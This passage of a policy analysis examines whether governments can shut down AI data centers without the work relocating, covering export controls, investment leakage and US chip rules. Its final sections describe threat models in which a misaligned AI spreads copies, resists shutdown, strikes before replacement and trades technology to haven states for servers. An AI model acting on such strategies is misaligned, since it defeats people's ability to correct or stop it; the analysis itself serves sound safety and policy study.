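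Newsom opened his veto message by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, but he did not say that any would leave. His main objection was that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. He also warned against "curtailing the very innovation that fuels advancement". Earlier that month he had spoken of a possible chilling effect, especially on open-source developers, which is a concern that people would build less rather than move their work to a state such as Texas.

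It is hard to tell the two fears apart from outside, and a governor has reason to give the more principled one in public. A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Whatever fear of relocation he had did not stop him from regulating the same companies. But SB 53 is much weaker and leaves out the shutdown requirement, so it is little evidence of whether he would have accepted a measure that could stop a model from running.

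### The European Union's delay

The EU's AI Act sets requirements for AI in "high-risk" uses such as hiring and credit scoring. These requirements were due to apply from August 2026. In July 2025 more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The European Commission refused, but four months later it proposed a delay. In May 2026 negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone the rules for most high-risk uses to December 2027 and the rules for AI built into regulated products to August 2028.

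The Commission's official reason for the delay was that the technical standards companies needed in order to comply were late, and it wanted the rules to start only once those were ready. Competitiveness was a second, openly stated motive. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge, said that European firms were often "held back by layers of rigid rules". The US government had also been threatening tariffs to press the EU to relax its digital laws. The missing standards would have justified some delay even without any fear for investment, so it is impossible to say how much each motive contributed.

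Concern about data centers relocating can have played only a small part in the delay. The AI Act, like SB 1047, applies to companies that sell in its territory wherever they are based, so a firm that moved its servers from Frankfurt to Zurich would still have to comply to sell to Germans. European officials had more reason to fear that start-ups would move or never begin, and that American companies would launch products late in Europe. The delay also left in place the Act's separate obligations for makers of general-purpose models, including the most powerful ones. A government that expected AI companies to leave would presumably have relaxed those obligations first.

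Maine is therefore the only one of the three whose official explanation cites a lost investment as the reason. In California and the EU, officials did worry about the industry, but their other objections could have been enough to explain the decisions.

### Whether new data centers really go elsewhere

Singapore provides the best evidence that a state that restricts data centers can lose investment to its neighbors. It was Southeast Asia's main data-center hub until it halted new development between 2019 and 2022 because of limits on energy, water and land. According to Tuoi Tre News, that halt and the AI boom after ChatGPT's release brought a surge of construction to Malaysia and then to Thailand, Indonesia, Vietnam and the Philippines. Krungsri's *Opportunities and challenges of Thai data centers in ASEAN* also describes investors turning to these countries as Singapore's rules tightened.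 The Malaysian state of Johor, across a causeway from Singapore, benefited most. Asia Times (2026) cites a projection by the property firm JLL that Malaysian capacity will reach 2,055 megawatts by the end of 2026, with another 3,500 megawatts planned.

Not all of this was leakage. Much of the demand did not exist when Singapore stopped building, and a small island could never have housed all of it. The Bitcoin hash rate presented the same problem, since growth that would have happened anyway looked like displacement. Singapore's existing data centers also kept running. Still, investors seem to respond to a halt, at least when a cheap alternative is a few kilometres away.

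*The Impact of Data Transfer Restrictions on Data Centre Geography* (Kässi and Lehdonvirta, 2026) examines how laws that make it harder to send personal data abroad affect where companies build data centers. It tracks the net number of data centers opening each year in 158 countries, 71 of which had adopted rules at least as strict as the EU's privacy law, the GDPR, by the end of 2024. The paper uses an event study, which compares the change in openings around the year a country adopted its law with the change over the same years in countries without one. This controls for lasting differences between countries and for worldwide changes over time.

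The study found no measurable response in most countries. But in economies with many consumer-facing businesses, which handle a lot of personal data, data-center openings rose by about one-third after a strict law. The study estimates that these countries would have roughly 22% fewer data-center sites without such laws. The increase in richer countries was weaker and less certain. The average for all countries was positive but too imprecise to rely on.

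Governments do not adopt privacy laws at random, so Kässi and Lehdonvirta looked for other explanations for the increase in openings. Openings had not been rising faster in the countries that later tightened their rules. Cryptocurrency mines, which handle no personal data but benefit from the same cheap land and industrial subsidies, showed no response. The increase was also larger where electricity was cheap. These checks make a coincidence less likely, though Kässi and Lehdonvirta acknowledge that they cannot rule out every other cause. Their data count sites, mostly those of large companies that publish accounts, so they are less informative about computing power.

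The result shows that strict rules do not always drive data centers away. A law that makes it harder to serve a country from abroad gives companies a reason to build there, if the country has enough customers. Disconnecting facilities has nearly the opposite effect, because it makes building locally riskier and does not stop foreign sites from serving the same customers. A government that fears losing AI investment might therefore combine a power to disconnect with rules that keep some data in the country. This would suit a large consumer market much better than a small host whose facilities mainly serve foreigners.

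There is much less evidence of projects leaving the United States for Latin America. The New Republic suggests that American companies may escape public anger by building there, citing recent growth in the region. Installed capacity in Mexico rose 142% between 2024 and 2026, and the American company CloudHQ announced a $4.8 billion campus there in September 2025. Google announced a data center in Uruguay worth about $850 million in 2024. But all of this came before the New York and Texas moratoria, and the article does not identify any project that moved to Latin America after an American state rejected it. Cheap land, renewable power and local demand are sufficient reasons to build in the region.

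Latin America's growth isn't especially fast for this industry. Mexico's increase is about 56% a year, and forecasters expect Brazil's market for hyperscale data centers to double between 2025 and 2030, or about 15% a year. The computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has been growing about 2.5-fold a year. These measures aren't directly comparable, since newer chips do more work per megawatt and per dollar, but they don't suggest that Latin America is taking a large share of AI computing from the United States. An American company moving its most advanced chips there would also face US controls on building abroad.

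### Bargaining power before and after construction

A company's threat to go elsewhere is strongest before it builds. In *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies, the Harvard economist Raymond Vernon described how companies lose this leverage, particularly in mining and oil. A government that wants a mine must offer good terms, because the company has the money and skill and could dig in another country. Once the company has spent the money, it cannot move the mine. The government also knows by then how profitable the mine is and may have learned to run it. So it demands higher taxes or stricter terms than it first agreed to, a pattern Vernon called the obsolescing bargain.

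A host state could impose much higher costs on an AI facility after it is built than before. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company plans to spend $10 billion on a facility, with $4 billion for the building, power and cooling and $6 billion for chips. Building in a rival country would cost $0.5 billion more. Before construction, the host can impose taxes or safety requirements costing up to $0.5 billion before the rival's site becomes cheaper. After construction, leaving would mean spending $4.5 billion on a new building and perhaps $1 billion on moving the chips and waiting for them to restart. The host can then impose up to $5.5 billion in extra costs, eleven times as much, before leaving becomes cheaper.

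Thailand's rules are a mild example of this pattern. Its existing data centers will have to meet standards set after they were built, and few owners will abandon a finished building over noise limits and water treatment rules.

Vernon's argument is weaker where technology changes quickly. In 1987, Stephen Kobrin tested it on manufacturing in developing countries and found that the bargain did not become obsolete as it had for mines and oil, particularly where technology kept changing. Companies kept their bargaining power because the host needed the next version of what they made. AI chips age within a few years, so an operator must regularly decide whether to put new ones in the old building. If it has empty space in another country, the host's advantage may last only until the chips are next replaced.

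An AI facility also differs from a mine because its workload, unlike ore, can be copied, so the host's control over the building does not extend to the workload inside it. An operator facing a $5.5 billion loss will probably obey an order to stop a dangerous operation at that site, then run the same model at another. The obsolescing bargain helps a host state control what happens on its own soil, which is valuable to a government worried about local harm, but it does little to reduce leakage.

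Even a host state with complete control over its finished AI facilities has to think about future ones. If computing power grows 2.5-fold in a year, the industry installs 1.5 new units for every unit that existed at the start, so investors can still choose the location of more than half the year-end total. They will remember how the host treated earlier facilities. Hosts will gain power if growth slows and more of the world's computing sits in finished buildings.

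The effect of those memories depends on how many projects the host state loses. Suppose that closing one facility spares the state 20 points of harm but loses it 5 points in tax and service, and that the future projects it expects are worth 60 points. Closure leaves the state better off if it drives away less than 15 points of future investment, a quarter of the total. The state is likely to lose a smaller share if rival hosts are tightening their rules at the same time, as Malaysia was in 2026, because investors then have fewer places to go.

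Singapore's experience suggests that investors will return after a pause if the location is good enough. After lifting its halt, it chose among competing developers, and in December 2025 it invited applications for at least another 200 megawatts, with half the power to come from green sources. But Singapore had only stopped approving new facilities. If a government shut down a finished facility, the owners would lose far more and might stay away for longer.

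## United States control over where AI facilities can go

A company that leaves one host state must move its work to another, where it will usually need American chips too. When Thailand paused its data centers, commentators expected projects to move to Malaysia or the Indonesian island of Batam. Since November 2026, sending advanced chips to Thailand, Malaysia or Indonesia has required a US government licence, unless the company receiving them is American. A company displaced by a host state may therefore have few places to move its work without US approval.

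### Territory, operators and chips

A government can have power over an AI facility if the facility is on its territory, is operated by one of the country's companies, or uses chips that depend on the country's technology. The host state has the most direct power because it can cut off the electricity. The operating company's home state can order it to stop a workload in any country, but this works only if the company obeys. The government of a chip supplier can usually only block further deliveries. Chips already installed keep running, although some proposals would build enforcement of an agreement into the chips.

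International law recognises a state's claim over what happens in its territory and, under the nationality principle, over what its companies do abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* calls a data center's operator a "jurisdictional hook", meaning the operator's nationality gives its home state a legal basis to act.

To estimate how far this control reaches, the study's researchers asked the AI search tool Perplexity in 2024 whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects". They checked its sources by hand and searched Google and industry databases when Perplexity found nothing clear. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries outside the United States, worth $360 billion in total. They counted a company as an operator if it ran the data center or provided cloud services from it.

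| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| From the host state (China excluded) | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | 0% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 25% |

American companies run relatively few projects, but these tend to be expensive. The true American share of investment could be higher, because the operator is unknown for more than a third of the total. Among projects with a known operator, American companies account for about 75% of the value. The sampling could also have distorted the result, since asking about "sovereign" projects is likely to turn up state-backed schemes and miss ordinary commercial sites. Chinese projects are probably undercounted too.

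The study combines its 48% with an estimate by Synergy Research Group that 54% of world capacity is in the United States. The other 46% is abroad, so the share with an American legal hook is

0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48) = 76%

Synergy's figure covers hyperscale data centers in general. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI computing is in the United States, 10% in China and 18% elsewhere. If American companies operate 56% of the computing elsewhere, that adds about 10 points, so about 82% of AI computing is either in the United States or run by American companies abroad.

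A home state's legal authority over a company does not guarantee control of the company's facilities abroad. The United States and China both have laws that make their companies hand over data stored abroad, but an order to refuse a customer or stop a workload goes further, and the host state might forbid the operator to comply. According to the study, home states will probably have to negotiate their claims to this kind of control with host states.

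US control extends further through chips. Every AI project whose GPUs the researchers could identify used American-designed ones. Factories in Asia make most of these chips, but US export rules also cover foreign-made products that rely on American technology. This gives Washington some influence over the roughly 8% of AI computing that is outside both the United States and China and has no known American operator.

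### The chip rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, administers US export controls. The document is an interim final rule, so it is binding even though the public can comment on it until 19 January 2027.

Under the rule, exporters need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk that the chips will be diverted to other buyers. Companies with American headquarters or an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. The commerce secretary can add other countries after consulting the secretary of state or the national security adviser.

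The rule also restricts remote access. US law already barred sales of the most advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies rented them in countries that could import them legally, according to The Express Tribune's *Trump says US to penalize firms building data centers abroad* (2026). An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data center anywhere in the world that provides a "significant" amount of computing to companies based in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Computing for commercial recommendation systems, such as those used by online shops, is exempt.

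Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it processes. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold equals about 760 of them.

The control continues to apply after the sale. A data center that later starts providing that much computing to a Chinese company needs a licence. One that was already doing so has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or it risks losing future chip supplies. The bureau also lists import restrictions and new licence requirements among its possible responses to countries that tolerate evasion.

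These controls are meant to limit Chinese access to computing. The remote-access control would not stop a Brazilian company from running a dangerous AI in Singapore. But the rule shows how the United States could keep displaced work from moving to a haven state. It could require licences for chips going there, refuse to grant them, and threaten operators that accept the work.

It provides much less control over the models themselves. The rule formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system from the Biden administration that the government never enforced, along with the export category for model weights. The government can still restrict a particular model by other means, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June.

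The rule is only weeks old, so there are no figures yet for chips or workloads that moved because of it. According to the Korean news site iNews24, Ong Kian Ming, a former Malaysian deputy trade minister, expected the tighter controls to reduce demand for AI computing in existing and new data centers in Southeast Asia. Malaysia had already said on 12 November that it was considering its own law to oversee data centers and the use of powerful chips.

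### The "tremendous tax"

The day after the chip rule took effect, President Trump said American companies building data centers abroad would face "a tremendous tax". *Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Trump had not yet told his own officials about the tax. He said the government would not allow companies to build abroad, then added "If they do that, they can", so he seems to have meant a penalty rather than a ban.

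He mentioned a project in Finland without naming the company. Google had announced a €13 billion investment in four sites there in September. Trump objected at the time and asked Google to reconsider, saying that the company found American permits too hard to get, according to ServerNews' *Дональд Трамп «не рад» плану Google развивать ИИ в Финляндии* (2026).

Stan (2026), in *Trump says he will tax US companies that build data centres abroad*, notes that the White House's summary of the news conference repeated the remarks, but that none of its releases that day set out a policy. The White House appears not to have announced a rate or start date by early December. ABC News' *Trump says he plans to penalize companies that build data centers* (2026) reports that a new tax would normally need an act of Congress, and that Democrats won control of Congress in November's elections.

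| Measure | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Licences for advanced chips going to the five named countries | Law since 19 November |
| Licences for large-scale remote computing for Chinese companies | Law since 19 November, with a 90-day deadline for existing providers |
| Tax on American companies that build data centers abroad | A spoken statement, with no published proposal |
| Malaysian law on data centers and chip use | Under consideration |

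The tax would also work against the chip rule. The rule's exemption gives American companies an advantage over other developers in Malaysia or Thailand, but the tax would penalise them for building there. Trump's stated reason was that otherwise "China will take all of them". However, if foreign customers still want local data centers and American companies stop building them, Chinese companies would face less competition for the contracts.

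### If a small host state acts

Suppose a host state with 1% of the world's AI computing capacity closes its facilities when 90% of capacity is in use everywhere. If the world total is 100 units, the closure displaces 0.9 units of work. Under the absorption formula, other countries have enough spare capacity for all of it, but the United States controls most of that capacity.

| Where the capacity is | Units | Idle units |
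|---|---|---|
| United States | 72 | 7.2 |
| American operators in other countries | 10 | 1.0 |
| Other operators outside the United States and China | 8 | 0.8 |
| China | 10 | 1.0 |

If Washington agrees with the closure, it can tell American operators at home and abroad to refuse the displaced work. That rules out 8.2 idle units but leaves 1.8, twice what the work needs. Washington can then warn the remaining operators outside China that they will get no more chips if they take the work. Even if they all refuse, China's 1.0 idle units would be just enough to handle it.

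American agreement is most useful when an American company owns the workload. The US government can order the company not to restart it anywhere, so idle capacity in China no longer matters. American agreement is least useful against an open-weight model, which anyone in China with enough chips can run.

American operators have nine times the idle capacity that the displaced work needs, so they could take it on if Washington disagrees with the closure. They could also ship more chips to a neighbouring state, using their exemption if that state is one of the five. The US government could retaliate by adding the host state to the licence list, although the rule's stated reason for listing a country is the risk of diversion, which is unrelated to disconnecting a facility. A president who wants data centres at home might welcome the work moving to the United States, which would then be the haven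 state.

In the three-state example, a small state gained by acting alone only if the leakage rate was below 40%. American cooperation could bring the rate well below that, and opposition could push it close to 100%. A small host state therefore has more reason to find out what Washington will do than to estimate how likely dozens of other governments are to follow.

A host state would be wise to get Washington's answer in writing. Washington reversed its order against Anthropic within three weeks, and even Trump's officials had no warning of the tax. If the host state acted on an informal assurance, American companies could restart the work a month later.

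### If the United States acts

At 90% utilization, if the United States disconnected every AI facility on its territory, it would displace about 65 units of work. The rest of the world would have 2.8 idle units, enough to absorb about 4% of that work. If Washington also closed the facilities that American companies operate abroad, the displaced work would rise to 74 units and the idle capacity elsewhere would fall to 1.8, enough to absorb about 2%.

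More than half of those 1.8 units are in China. Operators elsewhere could expand, but they would need American chips, which the US government could withhold. China is the only other country with both a large stock of AI computing and a substantial chip industry. Trump said that the United States and China lead in AI and that "there really is no third place".

Total leakage would therefore be very low at first, although one dangerous workload could find room if its owner paid enough. The larger first-mover cost for the United States would be a weaker strategic position. Closing facilities on American territory would raise China's share of the world's working AI computing from 10% to 36%, even if China added no chips. If American operators also closed their facilities abroad, China's share would rise to 56%. An American government could find that unacceptable even if almost none of the displaced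 work moved to China.

Chinese companies had little AI computing to offer in other countries when the 775-project study ended its data collection in 2024. The projects they operated made up only 1% of the investment outside China and were mostly in parts of Africa and South Asia. The study identified only Chinese operators in eight countries and only American operators in 26. These figures are old for such a fast-growing industry, but they suggest that most of the Chinese alternative is in China.

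An agreement with China would address the remaining leakage and the loss of position. After meeting Xi Jinping in November, Trump said they had agreed to work on "joint guard rails" for AI, but he gave no details. Nothing he described would commit China to close a facility if the United States closed one.

### Smuggled, rented and Chinese chips

Smuggled chips made up about a third of China's AI computing power through 2025, by Epoch AI's median estimate. The remote-access control should be harder to evade through a large, well-known cloud provider, because the provider has to check who owns its customers. But the control depends on what the exporter or data center knows, and a customer can conceal its identity by going through a chain of resellers.

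The threshold also leaves plenty of room for inference. The trillion-parameter model in the earlier example needed at least 13 H100s to run, so 760 could hold 58 copies. The rule adds together the computing power of data centers that share resources over a network, which makes it harder to split a large training run among small sites. But a company that only wants to answer users' requests can rent from several unconnected sites and stay below the threshold at each. That may be acceptable for stopping China from training advanced models, but it would be a serious gap in an effort to stop every copy of a dangerous model.

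Chinese-made chips also limit American control. *Trump Defends Data Centers* (Rainey, 2026) reports Trump's claim that the United States was "10 years ahead of China in chipmaking". That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's count of world AI computing, which already includes Chinese chips. An operator would need more of these weaker chips and more electricity, but a haven state with cheap power might accept that. If the United States cut off such a state, it would give Chinese chipmakers a new customer.

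### Resentment among dependent states

Many governments have paid for local data centers to gain more control over their own computing. But an American company may operate those data centers, and the US government may be able to decide whether they get new chips. The 775-project study suggests that these governments could turn to substitute technology or rearrange their supply chains over time. It also found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable American or Chinese operator in countries such as India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa.

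The best evidence that dependent states can push back is the US decision not to enforce the AI Diffusion Rule. The government announced that decision in May 2025 after protests from American companies and allied governments, according to Morrison Foerster. The new rule names only five countries and exempts American companies in all of them, so it creates fewer opponents.

The United States would need the cooperation of some of the same governments to keep displaced work from resuming. It could threaten their chip supplies, but each threat would give them another reason to look for a different supplier. They would also have reason to suspect a commercial motive if the United States told them to refuse the work while urging its own companies to build at home. The request would be easier to accept if the United States refused the same work within its own borders.

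## Shutting down part of an AI system that is itself the threat

In every case so far, people decided where the displaced work went. Writers on AI safety also consider a case in which the AI itself tries to avoid shutdown. A misaligned AI has goals that conflict with those of the people who built it. Suppose many copies of such an AI are running in several countries, and a host state can disconnect only those on its own territory.

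Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the foundation Open Philanthropy and later joined Anthropic, explained why the number of copies matters in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022). Other writers had imagined an AI far more intelligent than any human. Karnofsky argued that AIs of roughly human ability could defeat humanity by outnumbering it. He assumed a model that takes 10³⁰ calculations to train and 10¹⁴ calculations a second to run. The computing power that trained it could then run one copy for

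10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

or 300 million copies for a year each. That is about 6% of the world's working-age population. The obvious reply is that humans can switch off the servers. Karnofsky expected this to make life harder for the AIs but not to stop them, because a large population of them would probably find some servers that humans could not shut down.

### The argument that acting alone is futile

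A government that could disconnect its share of the copies might decide against it for four reasons:

1. Copies of the weights exist in other countries.
2. Other states will keep running them.
3. The remaining copies are enough to do the harm.
4. Acting alone warns or provokes the system.

If the first three are true, disconnection achieves nothing. If the fourth is true as well, it makes matters worse.

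Copies of a commercial model's weights almost certainly exist abroad. Vox points out that models such as Claude and ChatGPT already run across several data centers. The main exception is a new, unreleased model, which may exist only in the cluster that trained it and in a backup or two. A host state that acts before release might hold every copy. Even where copies exist abroad, they show only that the system could continue.

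Whether other states would keep running the copies is much less certain. Karnofsky gives some reason to expect it in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, an interview recorded in July 2025. He thinks that if Anthropic withdrew from AI development, its rivals would say, "This is awesome! Now we have a better chance of winning". He rejects the idea that AI companies are in a prisoner's dilemma, because many of them would not want to slow down even if all the others did. Governments with the same attitude would welcome the customers of a state that disconnected. But Karnofsky was talking about companies racing to build AI, and a government that learns it is hosting a system that has attacked people faces a very different choice.

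RAND, an American research organisation, has tested how US officials might make that choice. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a crisis exercise in which current and former officials and policy analysts played the president's senior security advisers. The players first heard about a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the scenario, they learned that AI agents outside anyone's control had carried it out and were spreading worldwide. All four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital. Players also said it was worth isolating data centers that the attackers might have compromised, whoever was responsible.

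These results are a reason to doubt that other states would carry on as before, but the players were advising only the United States, and the scenario told them who the attacker was. Before they knew, they considered incompatible responses. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war and prepared to confront China, but they thought an attack by a rogue AI would require working with China quickly. If a host state blames an AI, neighbours that suspect a foreign government may not follow its lead.

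### Whether the remaining copies are enough

As in the three-state example, the value of a partial shutdown depends on whether the harm falls as units close or persists until the last one is gone. Breaking into thousands of networks or developing new weapons takes a lot of work, so disconnecting some copies of the AI slows it down. But if the AI has already finished designing a weapon, a single surviving copy can pass the design on.

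Karnofsky concedes in the Cold Takes essay that if the threat became obvious, humans could drastically reduce the AIs' numbers, and so their labor, by shutting down the few areas where most of the servers are. He thinks the AIs would therefore need a "headquarters" where they could run servers safely.

His larger figures are less encouraging. Shutting down 40% of 300 million copies would leave 180 million, still far more than any country's armed forces. A partial shutdown helps most when the system is barely large enough to do the harm, which is more likely early on.

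### An example with 1 million copies

Suppose 1 million copies of an AI system are working on a dangerous project that will take them six months. The acting state hosts 40% of them and disconnects all 400,000. The other 600,000 keep working, and their number grows back to 1 million. The doubling times in the table are invented.

| Time for the remaining copies to double | Time to return to 1 million | Time to finish the project | Delay |
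|---|---|---|---|
| They never grow | Never | 10 months | 4 months |
| 12 months | 8.8 months | 7.9 months | 1.9 months |
| 1 month | 22 days | 6 months and 5 days | 5 days |
| 1 week | 5 days | 6 months and 1 day | 1 day |

If the lost copies are not replaced, the remaining 600,000 need ten months to do work that 1 million could do in six. If the copies double every month, the work is delayed by only five days, because most of the lost copies are soon replaced. The state bears the full cost of disconnection in both cases.

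The loss is more lasting if the system was still growing when the state acted. Let s be the share of copies that the state closes and d the doubling time. The system then reaches every later size with a delay of

d × log₂(1 / (1 − s))

For a 40% share, this is 0.74 doubling times. If a second state then shuts down another 400,000 copies, only 200,000 of the 600,000 remain, and the system loses a further 1.58 doubling times. Shutting down the same number of copies therefore causes more than twice as much delay the second time. The first mover gets the least delay from its closure, which is another reason for it to care about who follows.

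By the same formula, a single surviving copy needs about 20 doublings to grow back to 1 million, or 20 weeks at one doubling a week. If that copy can do nothing terrible until it has regrown, even a shutdown that misses it gains several months. If it can do the harm immediately, this is a weakest-link problem, for which the first mover in the three-state example needed a follow probability of 30%.

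### How fast copies could return

Regrowth depends mainly on how many chips the copies need. The trillion-parameter model in the Gulf calculations needed at least 13 H100s. If each copy had its own set of chips, 1 million copies would need 13 million H100s. Epoch AI's estimates for China imply a world total equivalent to very roughly 20 million H100s at the end of 2025, so other countries could not quickly make room for 400,000 displaced copies, and regrowth would have to wait for new chips. If the number of surviving copies then grew as fast as AI chip sales have recently, 2.5-fold a year, it would take almost seven months to return to 1 million.

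But one set of chips can run many copies at once. At 50 copies per set, a million copies would need about 260,000 H100s, little more than 1% of the world total. Operators abroad could probably find room for the displaced copies within days, as Amazon's customers did when they left the Gulf. A state therefore gains far more time by disconnecting an AI that uses much of the world's computing power than one that uses little.

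A delay of a few months helps only if governments use it. Suppose that, in each month before the project ends, there is a 10% chance that the other host states agree to close their copies too. The chance that they act in time is then 47% over six months and 65% over ten. The four-month delay in the top row of the table therefore raises the chance of stopping the project by 18 percentage points, while the five-day delay raises it by less than one percentage point.

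### Whether acting alone provokes the system

A misaligned AI that sees one government disconnect its copies may conclude that it has little time left. It might hide better, or attack before other governments act.

The objection is that leaving the AI alone may be more dangerous. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Karnofsky says the best strategy for such an AI would in many ways be to do nothing alarming, because frightened humans could slow it down or switch it off. It would be helpful and honest until people had put it in charge of almost everything. An AI that follows this strategy grows stronger as governments wait. It may also attack unprovoked. Developers regularly replace old models with new ones, and an AI that did not expect its successor to share its goals would have to act before it was replaced. Carl Shulman, a researcher on AI risk, suggests in Dwarkesh Podcast's *Carl Shulman (Pt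 2)* (2023) that some AIs would try to take over early for this reason.

An example with invented probabilities shows how disconnection can lower or raise the risk of a successful attack. Suppose that an AI left alone has a 50% chance of attacking later and would succeed 80% of the time, so the risk of a successful attack is 40%. Disconnection raises the chance of an attack to 90%, but the AI is weaker now and would succeed only 30% of the time, so the risk falls to 27%. If it could already succeed 60% of the time, the risk would rise to 54%. With these figures, disconnection is the better choice as long as the AI's chance of success now is below about 44%. A government would struggle to estimate that chance, but it has good reason to think the chance is lower this year than it will be next year.

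Provoking the AI is most dangerous once it can make credible threats. Shulman asks whether a government would destroy server farms if the AI had shown that it could kill most of the country's citizens. He thinks many would hesitate, and might accept promises of good treatment that they could not check. That makes it very hard for a single state to disconnect the AI at this late stage. But an AI that openly made such a threat would prove to every other government that the danger was real.

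The more powerful alternatives to a government disconnecting its own share of the system appear worse. Vermeer (2025), in *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, examines three measures that the United States might be able to take alone and that could have worldwide effect. The first is to damage electronics with nuclear explosions in space. Vermeer estimates that covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions, which other nuclear powers could mistake for a first strike. The second is to shut down the internet, which would at best contain the AI and would also cripple the human response. The third, releasing specialised AI programs to hunt the rogue AI or compete with it for computing power, is still speculative.

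Vermeer concludes that none of these is likely to be reliable. His study excludes local measures such as cutting power to data centers, but he thinks they would probably be better than a nuclear pulse where the targets are known and a global effect is unnecessary. He also argues that governments could respond quickly in many places at once if they had planned together. Disconnection by one state is weak against a system spread over many countries, but it would be essential to a joint response.

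### Disconnection as evidence

A government gives up almost nothing by issuing a warning, so other governments may ignore it. A state that gives up tax revenue, services and future investment to disconnect an AI shows that it believes its warning. Economists and political scientists call such an act a costly signal.

The signal works only if a state with weak evidence would be unlikely to pay the same price. Suppose other governments think there is a 20% chance that the acting state has strong evidence of danger. They expect a state with strong evidence to disconnect 60% of the time and a state with weak evidence to do so 5% of the time. After it disconnects, the chance that its evidence is strong rises to

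(0.2 × 0.6) / (0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.05) = 75%

If states with weak evidence would disconnect 30% of the time, the figure is only 33%. Closing data centers would therefore persuade fewer people if the government already resented their noise or water use, as Thailand's did, or if the state had only one small facility to lose.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would never use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They argue that sacrifices a state makes immediately, whatever it does later, are poor evidence of restraint. An aggressive United States would make them too, because it would gain even more from calming its rivals than a peaceful one would. Disconnection has less of this weakness as a signal, because a state that doubts the danger gains little by closing its own facilities unless it expects to benefit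 when its rivals close theirs.

Their analysis also suggests ways for a host state to strengthen the signal. It could publicly promise to keep the facility closed until foreign experts have inspected the model, so that reopening early would damage its reputation. It could also spend money that it recovers only by staying disconnected. Patell and Guest's example is bomb shelters, which are expensive to build but reduce a country's losses in a war. A host state's equivalent would be backup systems that let hospitals and banks work without the AI. Keeping the facility closed is also persuasive, because the government could stop its losses at any time by reopening it. A newly elected government might reopen it, so others may wait to see whether the policy survives a change of leaders.

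A government that accepts large losses to act shows that it is sincere, but it may still be mistaken about the threat. Other states will want to see the evidence, and the host may have little to show. Karnofsky notes that many customers use AI under agreements that require the company to delete all records of their use. After a serious incident, investigators might not even be able to tell that an AI was responsible. The players in Smith and colleagues' exercises wanted the US government to be able to analyse a suspect model quickly, and many noted that most of the necessary experts work for AI companies. A small host state would depend even more on the operator, which may not want to help prove that its product is dangerous.

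The need to persuade other governments also conflicts with the need to avoid alarming the AI. A state could disguise the disconnection as a power failure, but then other governments would not know it had acted deliberately. It could instead brief them privately, if they have a channel the AI cannot read. Players in one of the RAND exercises doubted that ordinary telecommunications would still be safe by then.

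### Offers to a haven state

An operator that has lost its facilities in one country can offer another country investment, jobs, tax revenue and cheap access to the model. If the operator does not accept that the model is dangerous, it can make these offers in good faith. That country can also check most of them by counting the chips or collecting the tax.

Shulman imagines a misaligned AI making offers of its own to governments that are behind in AI or isolated from the rest of the world, such as North Korea's, and to great powers such as China and Russia. It would give them advanced technology that helped them catch up, in return for servers and factories under its control. The technology could be worth an enormous amount to them, and the AI would lose nothing by sharing it. His interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, doubted that any government would be foolish enough to accept. Shulman replied that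 the AI could argue, among other things, that its goals did not require harming anyone who helped it. A government might also not know what it was dealing with, because the AI could act through human partners.

A haven state would have good reason to distrust such an offer. Shulman suggests that the AI could reduce this distrust by handing over technology whose immediate benefits the government could verify. But the reasoning that Patell and Guest apply to states suggests that early gifts would be very weak evidence of good faith. An AI that planned to betray its host would be just as willing to make them as an honest one, since it would need the servers first. Shulman's own historical comparison also gives the host reason for caution, because the Spanish gradually subjugated the local groups that had helped them overthrow the Aztec empire.

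The two sides would also have trouble making binding promises. According to *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), commitments by AI agents may be credible only to the extent that humans cannot intervene. A haven state that wanted a believable promise from the AI might therefore have to give up its best protection, the power to disconnect it. Unlike the host of a mine, the state would also lose bargaining power after construction, as the AI gained its own power supply, factories and defences.

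These dangers might not deter a haven state that thinks another country will accept the offer anyway. Suppose that hosting the AI adds 10 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would do the state 1,000 points of harm. If no other country would host the AI, refusing is worth 100 points to the state, so the AI or its operator would have to offer more than that. If another country is 90% likely to accept, refusing prevents only a tenth of the danger, so an offer worth just over 10 points is enough.

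This problem gets worse as the number of possible havens grows. If 29 other countries are each 5% likely to accept, independently of the rest, the chance that at least one accepts is 77%, and the necessary offer falls from 100 points to about 23. If each is only 1% likely to accept, the necessary offer is about 75. A state that refuses publicly and convincingly therefore raises the offer needed to win over every other state, even if the AI never approached the state that refused.

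## Agreements on ozone, carbon and corporate tax that tried to stop relocation

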